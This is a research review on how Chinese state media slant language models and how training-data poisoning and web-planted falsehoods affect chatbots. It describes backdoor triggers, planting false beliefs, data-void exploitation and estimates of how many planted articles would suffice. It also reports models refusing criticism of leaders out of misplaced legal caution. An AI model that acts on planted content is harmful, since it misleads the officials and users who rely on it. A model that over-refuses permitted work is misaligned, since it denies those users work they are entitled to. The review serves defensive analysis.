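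The first study compared two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. One collection had about 530,000 newspaper articles that the researchers had traced to scripts from the central government. The other had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article to suggest copying. Two research assistants checked a sample, and even among the weakest matches they judged 86% and 95% of pairs to involve copying.

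More than 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese pages, matched state text. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. By the same method, 12 times as many pages matched state text as matched Chinese Wikipedia.

Only about 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites. The rest were on a wide range of sites, including those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. This explains much of the difference from the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found, though the two teams also used different datasets. A developer who excluded state media sites would therefore leave most of this text in.

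The 1.64% is a share of pages, and most of the matching pages overlap only in some passages, so the state's share of the words is smaller. Some of the overlap is also standard official phrasing that anyone writing about a party congress in China would use. But the two collections cover only a small part of what the Chinese state publishes. The match rate was higher when the team ran the comparison with articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of state television news.

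CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state text in their models. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether they completed the rest almost word for word. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as for the other phrases.

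That is a high rate, given that Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that an older model could reproduce about 1% of its training data. But they had picked the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorised, so 10% is not an estimate of the share of state media that a model has memorised. Many of the phrases are also slogans, and a model could have learned "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" from a critic who quoted it. To address this, the team also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, and the models could reproduce some of those too. Commercial models have therefore very likely trained on this material, though the amount is unknown.

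### Adding state news to a small model

To test whether such text changes answers, the ideal experiment would train the same large model twice, with and without state media. That costs too much, so for the third study Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model with almost no Chinese state media in its training data, and trained it further. They did this separately with three kinds of Chinese text:

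- news articles that the government had scripted;
- articles on similar subjects from state-controlled media, without a script;
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that did not match state text.

Each version then got the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new version's answer about half the time. It picked the answer from the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

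This figure measures how often the answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer sentence counts as much as a reversal. Some answers did reverse. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country and used the phrase "people's democracy". The version trained on unscripted state media also answered no and described the system as a hybrid, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic.

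All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the 80% came from training on Chinese. Scripted news had the largest effect, and the effect of the script itself is how much more it changed the answers than the other two kinds did. The training also changed answers in other languages, including English. It had more effect in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, than in languages such as Spanish.

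Commercial models are trained under very different conditions. In the experiment every added document was a scripted article, while in CulturaX about one Chinese page in 61 matches state text. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could counteract the scripts. The scripts also came at the end of pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the problem of order and present the result as a plausible mechanism. They repeated the experiment with a version of Llama 3.1, but that model is also small, with eight billion parameters. The result shows that state news can tilt a model, and more than other Chinese text does, but we can't estimate from it how far GPT or Claude has been tilted.

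### The same question in Chinese and English

For commercial models, Waight and colleagues compared answers in different languages. A model's answers in Chinese draw more on Chinese training text, so if state media have an effect, the answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?", each asked in both languages. The answers were translated so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more positive about its subject, without knowing which language each was originally written in. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

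The team then repeated the test with more questions and used a model as the judge. The Chinese-language answer was the more favourable one in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For both companies, the larger model had the higher percentage. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern. It is therefore unlikely that answers in Chinese are just more polite about every government.

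People rarely ask a chatbot whether somebody is a dictator, so the fifth study used questions that real people had written. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and others came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party, and the answers were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers also found that half of the Chinese-speaking users who raised Chinese politics with ChatGPT wanted it to write something, such as a school essay or work document, while 30% wanted information or an opinion. An official drafting a memo would belong to the first group and may not think of the request as political.

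False claims are also more common in answers in Chinese. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users, and the chatbots were far more likely to repeat the claims in Mandarin than in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the sources and systems that chatbots use in each language. Some of these chatbots search the web, so the difference may come from retrieval as much as from training.

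A gap between languages also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The gap would look the same if slant in English-language media made the English answer too harsh. The comparison can also miss a model that is slanted in both languages. On the studies' companion website, *Model Audit* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, a score of only 59% for the same comparison, because its English answers already describe China's political system in the state's own terms. In *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models with each other, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

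### Other countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries with little press freedom. The sixth study covered 37 countries, including Georgia, Vietnam and Finland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This restriction makes it more likely that a country's own media dominate the training text about its politics. The team asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

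The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in the national language rather than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern mostly held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, which suggests that the languages of countries with less press freedom don't produce more favourable answers in general.

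This is still a correlation between countries. Countries with little press freedom tend to differ from Finland or Norway in other ways that could affect a model. Some have much less text online, and developers may do less post-training in their languages. People may also write more warmly about their government out of patriotism or fear, without copying state media. The checks rule out some of these explanations, but they can't show that state media is the cause.

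The restriction to single-country languages also leaves out Arabic, Spanish and French, which many governments use. In those languages, one state's media compete with media from other countries, so any single government probably has a weaker effect.

### Newer models

Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated several of them for the companion website. In *Model Audit*, nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, answered the questions from the fourth study. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* found that the 37-country pattern also persisted. The tests don't include the latest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

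The new results are not fully comparable with the originals. For the new models, the team dropped any question that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed about a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in the 37-country test but only 2.5% of GPT-5.5's. The original studies mostly kept such refusals. Most of the new comparisons used a panel of six models as judges, an improvement on the original tests, in which Claude 3 Opus judged its own answers.

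*Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models also recited more state text. This is plausible because larger models generally memorise more, but part of the increase may come from the method. The team told the new models to continue each phrase without comment and had not given the old ones that instruction. The newer models may also have memorised more of everything, so more recitation doesn't necessarily mean more slant.

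### Is state media the cause?

Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that the influence of state media control best explains the results of all six together. The case is strongest for China. Chinese state text is in a public training dataset, commercial models can recite some of it, and adding it to a small model's training produces the kind of slant seen in commercial models. State influence explains these results together better than any alternative does. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has compared a commercial model with a version trained without the state text.

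Censorship could produce much of the same slant even if the training data contained no state articles. If the Chinese government deletes criticism, the remaining Chinese text is more favourable to it, even when ordinary people wrote all of that text. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state media control, so this doesn't contradict their conclusion. But developers can't fully correct the slant by trying to filter out state articles, because filtering doesn't restore deleted criticism.

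Another possible cause is the developers' post-training. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten models with requests to write criticism of political leaders. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. The board ran the tests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. That looks more like misplaced caution about the law than something learned from propaganda. Outright refusals can't explain the gap between Chinese and English in the newer models, because the team excluded them, but milder caution in Chinese answers could account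 for some of it.

Even where state media cause the slant, it is not evidence of a campaign to influence models. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and Chinese newspapers printed them for Chinese readers. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, though they worry that governments will now have a reason to pursue it. A government could not copy the effect just by paying for websites. China's state-written text is widespread on the Chinese web because the state can order newspapers to print it, other sites copy it, and censors remove much of what contradicts it. The Pravda network has none of these advantages in English.

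With this kind of slant, a ministry that asks about China in Chinese would get a more favourable answer than one that asks the same model in English. A foreign ministry in Tokyo that asks in Japanese might get an answer somewhere in between, if the spillover into Japanese in the small model also occurs in large ones. Analysts could easily check for this slant by asking the same question in two languages and comparing the answers. But the check would miss a slant that is present in both languages, as it is in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

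## How little planted text is enough to change a trained model?

In experiments, 250 planted documents have been enough to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contains a particular phrase. The researchers did not test whether 250 articles could change a model's view of a war, though people often cite the result as if they had. Experiments closer to propaganda have changed models' preferences and factual answers, but often under conditions that a propagandist could not arrange. Post-training weakened some of these effects and left others in place. None of the experiments tested a current commercial model.

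### The 250-document result

The figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Larger models got more training text, as they would in practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training text. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish.

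A model that learned the pattern wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produced nonsense. Security researchers call this a backdoor. A hundred documents did not create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

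The team got a similar result with a trigger that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Again, the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the training text.

A propagandist would gain little from either backdoor, because an official asking about a border clash would not type the trigger and would notice if the answer turned into gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, or test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

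DFRLab nevertheless cited the study in its audit of Russian and Chinese propaganda, as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of even very large models. The study tested whether a trigger made models produce gibberish, not whether planted text changed their answers about Ukraine. Its largest model was also not very large, with 13 billion parameters compared with 405 billion in the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

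### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make models harder to poison as their datasets grow. But a larger dataset gives no protection if a fixed number of documents is enough.

Suppose a propagandist publishes many distinct versions of the Kessen article, each about 800 tokens long. The table compares 250 articles with the number needed to reach two shares of the training data that researchers have used in experiments. It counts only articles that get through the developer's filters.

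| Training text | Share made up by 250 articles | Articles needed for 0.001% | Articles needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (a 600-million-parameter model in the study) | 0.0017% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (a 13-billion-parameter model in the study) | 0.00008% | 3,250 | 325,000 |
| 5.93 trillion tokens (the Olmo 3 mix) | 0.000003% | 74,000 | 7.4 million |

The assessment of a real campaign depends on whether the threshold is a fixed number of pages or a share of the dataset. Between 500 and 3,200 English Pravda pages might survive filtering. That is more than the fixed threshold of 250, though the pages cover many subjects. But it is less than a twentieth of what a share of 0.001% would require in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's.

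A fixed number of planted documents might work for a trigger but not for a false claim. The trigger appears only in those documents, so no other text trains the model to continue it differently. A false claim about a well-covered war, however, competes with thousands of pages that give a different account.

On this account, the effect of planted text depends on its share of the pages on the same subject. If 50 other pages mention Kessen, 250 planted articles make up five-sixths of the training pages about it. Added to 500,000 pages on how a major war began, the same 250 articles would be only about one page in 2,000.

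The poisoned share of the training data is still a sensible measure for other purposes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, analyzes how a model's overall quality falls as that share rises. A loss of overall quality is a different kind of damage from a single false belief.

### Planting preferences and false facts in pretraining

In an early test of planted beliefs, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted. The planted text was short dialogues that favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The effect didn't need a trigger phrase in the question, so it could reach anyone who asked about those subjects. Even after post-training,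 the poisoned models leaned towards the planted answers.

The 0.1% share was 100 million tokens, as much text as 125,000 Kessen articles. The team planted 100 different comparisons, so an even split would have given each one the equivalent of 1,250 articles. They tried smaller shares only with gibberish, which still worked at 0.001%.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested preferences at smaller shares of planted text, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, the largest model favoured the chosen company in 52.5% of test comparisons with no planted text, 63.7% with 0.001% planted text and 71.5% with 0.1%. Using a hundred times as much planted text therefore increased the effect from 11.2 to 19 percentage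 points.

These figures also help show whether the effect depends on the amount of planted text or its share of the training data, although the paper does not use them that way. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a share of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was therefore trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much planted text, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The effect followed the amount of planted text rather than its share, even though the larger model was trained on about 11 times as much other text.

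So the fixed-number rule may hold for some preferences as well as for triggers, at least before post-training. A few hundred articles' worth of text was enough for a noticeable shift. But the clean models had almost no preference between the companies, so the planted text had little to overcome. A few hundred articles would have much more to overcome on a question like who invaded whom in Ukraine, where most of the training text agrees.

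Gibberish is also easier for developers to remove. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting the training text with a model, as some developers do, eliminated planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted beliefs. They also estimated that text posted in public comment sections would reach a training dataset from about 0.13% of crawled pages, after allowing for pages without comments, failed extraction and filtering.

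Medical falsehoods have changed models at the smallest of these shares. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, yet they matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks. These errors are closer to propaganda than gibberish is, because a reader could believe them. But 0.001% of a whole dataset can be a large or small share of the text on one subject, depending on how often the dataset covers it. According to the study's supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are common in The Pile, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest terms counted.

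### Teaching a finished model something false

Other researchers start with a finished model and train it further on documents written as if a false claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In runs with fewer documents, the model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

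The result depended on how plausible the claim was. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the false law in physics problems but could still identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text about it. The model usually kept more plausible claims, both when the researchers warned it that it had been trained on something false and when a second model argued against the claims over four turns.

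One of the plausible claims was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. The model's original training data ended before then, so it contained no reports to the contrary. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell true from false claims using the model's internal activity. In a smaller Llama model, the classifiers detected most of the implanted falsehoods but none of those about events after the training data ended. A false report from Kessen would have the same advantage, because it would describe a new event, contradict nothing in the model's training data and sound like ordinary news.

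The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, so attributing a claim to an invented institute may not make a model more likely to learn it.

As in Waight and colleagues' experiment, the planted text was added in a final round of training, where it made up half of the training text. We therefore can't infer from the results how many articles a propagandist would need to put on the web.

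In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) also used very high shares. They continued the pretraining of several models on a mixture of facts and false counterparts. With 50% to 100% poisoning, more than 55% of answers changed from correct to false. They call this "moderate" poisoning. A campaign might be able to supply half of the text in a data void, but not on a well-covered war.

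In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used real misinformation from Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of a short training run, and then asked it open questions about the fires.

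Fifteen of the model's 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with one after training on neutral text and three after training on corrected posts. The claim appeared in seven of nine public briefings the model was asked to write. Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183, so an audit that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

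Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether a false fact affects a decision that depends on it. They trained eight models on wrong capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements per country. They then used a fixed rule to choose one of eight cities from each model's yes-or-no answers. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But the rule chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the true capitals. A falsehood that a model repeats nearly every time may therefore have much less effect on decisions based on its answers.

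None of these experiments measured slanted framing. The closest is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), which studied whose opinions a model adopts in a debate. The researchers trained copies of an eight-billion-parameter model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok. The original model and the Wikipedia version adopted the opinions of left-wing users more readily, while the Grokipedia version adopted those of right-wing users more readily. Training text can change which arguments a model accepts without teaching it any specific falsehood. But each copy's political training text came from a single source, which a web campaign could not achieve.

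### What survives post-training

The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded in post-training. In the largest model, a shift of 19 points fell to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text had no dialogue labels, making it more like an ordinary web page, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, differences of two or three points may be noise.

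Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted preferences and factual errors persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their post-training used different data and an additional stage that rewards preferred answers, so the type of post-training may matter as much as the amount of planted text. Waight and colleagues gave a small Llama model a pro-government slant, which also survived post-training in English.

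Some backdoors have also survived post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a trigger that made the model produce gibberish still worked, but one meant to make it obey harmful requests did not. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful triggered behaviour survived clean post-training and became stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

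That is the opposite of the trend with brand preferences. One possible explanation is that post-training includes many questions that call for balanced comparisons but almost never includes the trigger, so it corrects the preference but not the backdoor. If so, post-training would reduce a crude bias on a familiar subject more than it would correct a false fact about a place like Kessen, which it is unlikely to mention. Nobody has tested this directly.

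### Can a developer repair a poisoned model?

The experiments also count against DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger that made the model switch languages. Churina and colleagues reversed up to 56.8% of the changed answers by patching the model's internal signals. Post-training, which developers do anyway, removed most of the brand preferences in the larger models.

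But more training does not always help. When Tian and Rizoiu continued to train poisoned models on text that did not mention the affected countries, the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals worked much better. In one experiment, the models again preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons.

Even then, the decisions did not recover. The fixed rule picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for clean models that had the same extra training. That was when false statements had completely replaced the true ones. When the two appeared together, as they normally would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Damage from web text is probably easier to repair than the first result suggests. Still, a developer who tests a model only with direct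 questions could conclude too early that it is repaired.

Targeted correction also requires the developer to know what is wrong. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves detectable signs inside a model, which might help developers find the problem. One of its test cases was the claim that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they had actually rejected. But that experiment used 40,000 documents on a single claim in a separate round of training. A few hundred articles scattered through a web dataset would probably leave fainter signs.

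A full retrain has the same problem, because the new model will also learn from the planted text unless the developer finds and removes it.

### What is unknown about current models

The largest model that researchers trained from scratch in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the Olmo 3 mix. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, researchers added the planted documents in a separate final stage of training. Leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments under the same conditions.

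The evidence on model size does not support a clear prediction either. Larger models lost more of a planted brand preference in post-training, but kept more of a triggered behaviour. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models. These studies differed in what was planted and how, so extending any one trend to a model like GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be a guess.

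Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test this themselves by planting harmless patterns in their own training data, at several shares of the data, and checking which ones remain in the finished model. For government advice, the most useful version would plant invented but harmless claims about both obscure and well-known places, in ordinary prose without a trigger. Developers would then learn how many articles it takes to plant each kind of claim, and whether the number is closer to 250 or 74,000.

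## How often do chatbots that search the web repeat planted claims?

Published rates range from 5% to about 70%. Auditors asked about different subjects, worded their questions differently and counted different things as failures, which explains much of the spread. In two audits that used neutral questions, chatbots confirmed a false claim in 5% and 10% of answers. On subjects chosen because they had little reliable coverage, two models stated the claim as true in about 20% and 34% of answers. Most auditors ask about claims they already know to be false or contested, so these rates don't show how often an official would come across such a claim in ordinary work.

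### What the audits measured

Debate over this question began in March 2025, when NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network. Sadeghi (2025), who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, writes in *AI and Data Voids* that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time.

Two reports published that October gave lower figures. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about Kremlin claims, and 21 of the 416 answers supported the claim. In the ISD report *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted citations instead and found that 18% of answers cited Russian state-attributed sources.

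The 2026 results vary just as widely. NewsGuard's *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reported a 50% failure rate for Le Chat. Demos's *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine, tested five models on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake human rights group. NPR and NewsGuard found that six chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported the highest rate of repeated claims.

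| Audit | Systems | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Answers that repeat the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, tested April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 yes-or-no questions in English, 416 answers | Answers that confirm the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15 questions in five languages, 300 answers | Answers that cite a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
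| Blachez, April 2026 | Free version of Mistral's Le Chat | Ten claims about the Iran war, each worded three ways, 30 answers per language | Answers that repeat the claim | 50% in English, 57% in French |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | Five models, some of them old | 50 claims in English, French and German, 3,000 answers | Answers that treat the claim as legitimate or endorse it | 16.6% |
| NPR, tested July 2026 | Six chatbots | 15 claims in English, each worded two ways, 180 answers | Answers that do not clearly debunk the claim | About 25% |
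| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, 128 answers per model | Answers that repeat the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |

Two of the organisations, NewsGuard and the Index, have a commercial interest in the subject. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to filter answers. Sadeghi's article recommends one such product, and NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that its data "completely eliminated" false claims in a trial. The Index is a not-for-profit company, but it also sells related services and proposes a list of excluded sites as a partial remedy. Both organisations choose the claims they test, which affects the rates they find. However, NewsGuard also supplied the false narratives for NPR's experiment, which produced one of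 the more reassuring results.

### What counts as repeating a claim

The Index counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer then casts doubt on it. One of its questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia had not captured, according to the Index. Claude Sonnet 5 replied that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture, but that every report it could find came from Russian state media and it had found no independent confirmation. This answer repeats the claim by the Index's definition, although a careful analyst might write the same thing.

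The Index also reports that Claude presented 28% of the claims it repeated as true, while Mistral did so for 48%. These make up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, less than half the headline rates. The lower figures are the ones to compare with the other audits, though they may still include some claims that are disputed rather than false, since the Index tested both.

NewsGuard's 33% may have a similar problem. Alyukov and colleagues say that it mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, while Sadeghi says that the chatbots repeated the claims "as fact". Outsiders can't check which account is right, because NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules. It also usually withholds the scores of individual chatbots because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, naming the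 worst performer would distract from an industry-wide problem. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether a few weak products account for much of the 33%.

The Demos figure of 16.6% covers answers that endorsed the Foundation's stories or presented them as a legitimate part of a debate. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that in another 30.9% of answers, the models discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. An answer in this second group may contain nothing false, so 16.6% is a better measure of repeated propaganda than the combined 47.5%.

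Citations are an even less direct measure. The ISD audit counts a link to RT the same way whether the chatbot uses it to explain Russia's position or presents RT's claims as fact. Alyukov and colleagues, who recorded both citations and false answers, found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four used the links to support a false claim. The other 30 were not all harmless, since about a third presented the Pravda articles as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

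Reporters Without Borders also tested access to sources. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots in the test let users reach material from outlets under EU sanctions. The result is relevant to whether the companies comply with sanctions, but it doesn't show that the chatbots present the material as true.

NPR used a stricter standard than most, counting an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct reply, analysed the claim or its source accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Its warning that it could find no government confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph, so an official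 who copied the first paragraph into a memo would have left the warning out.

### The wording of the question

NewsGuard put each of its ten claims to Le Chat as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for text that would spread it. For the invented fire at Kessen, these might be "Did Norvian soldiers attack the guard post?", "Why did Norvian soldiers attack the guard post?" and "Write a breaking news story about the Norvian attack". In English, Le Chat repeated the false claim in response to one of the ten neutral questions, six of the leading questions and eight of the requests for text. In French, the counts were one, seven and nine.

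The requests for propaganda mainly test whether a chatbot will help somebody spread a lie. A chatbot can write the story from the request alone, so its compliance is weak evidence that planted web pages have influenced it. Without those requests, Le Chat's failure rate in English falls from 50% to 35%, or seven of 20 answers. NPR used only neutral and leading questions, and the six chatbots it tested failed to debunk the claim about a quarter of the time. So Le Chat looks less exceptional on comparable questions than it does in the headline.

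These samples are small, so one failure in ten neutral questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The pattern was nearly identical in French, which adds some confidence, but the French questions covered the same ten claims.

Wording had a smaller effect on citations in the ISD audit. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to requests for evidence supporting a fixed opinion. One neutral question asked whether NATO countries were divided over the war, while the biased version asked why NATO had started it. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because searching for evidence of an accusation turns up sources that make it. ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for the requests for evidence as for the neutral questions, while Grok cited roughly the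 same number for both.

Officials sometimes ask questions that assume a false claim is true. An official who has just read that Norvian soldiers attacked Kessen may ask why they did it without asking whether they did. Chatbots sometimes correct the false assumption. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR's team asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the question.

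### Subjects with little reliable coverage

A journalist's joke shows how easily one page can fill a data void. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. The article ranked him first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site did not get much traffic. Yet within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the ranking. According to Germain's account in Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, Claude did not repeat it, and the others sometimes noted that it might be a joke.

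Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) covers the stunt, but its title is misleading. A day is too short for a page to reach a model through training, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. The page had almost no competition in search results because hardly anybody had looked for the subject before, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out. By 25 February, one of Schneier's readers had asked Grok the question, and Grok described the article as deliberately fake, presumably because searches now also returned news coverage of the stunt.

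Political claims show a similar pattern. Alyukov and colleagues asked three general questions on well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. They also asked ten questions about more specific claims, such as whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in Sumy, and 34 of the 320 answers linked to a Pravda site. NewsGuard's tests also suggest that coverage matters. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, all except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. In a working paper, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, likewise found more inaccurate answers where reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones were plentiful.

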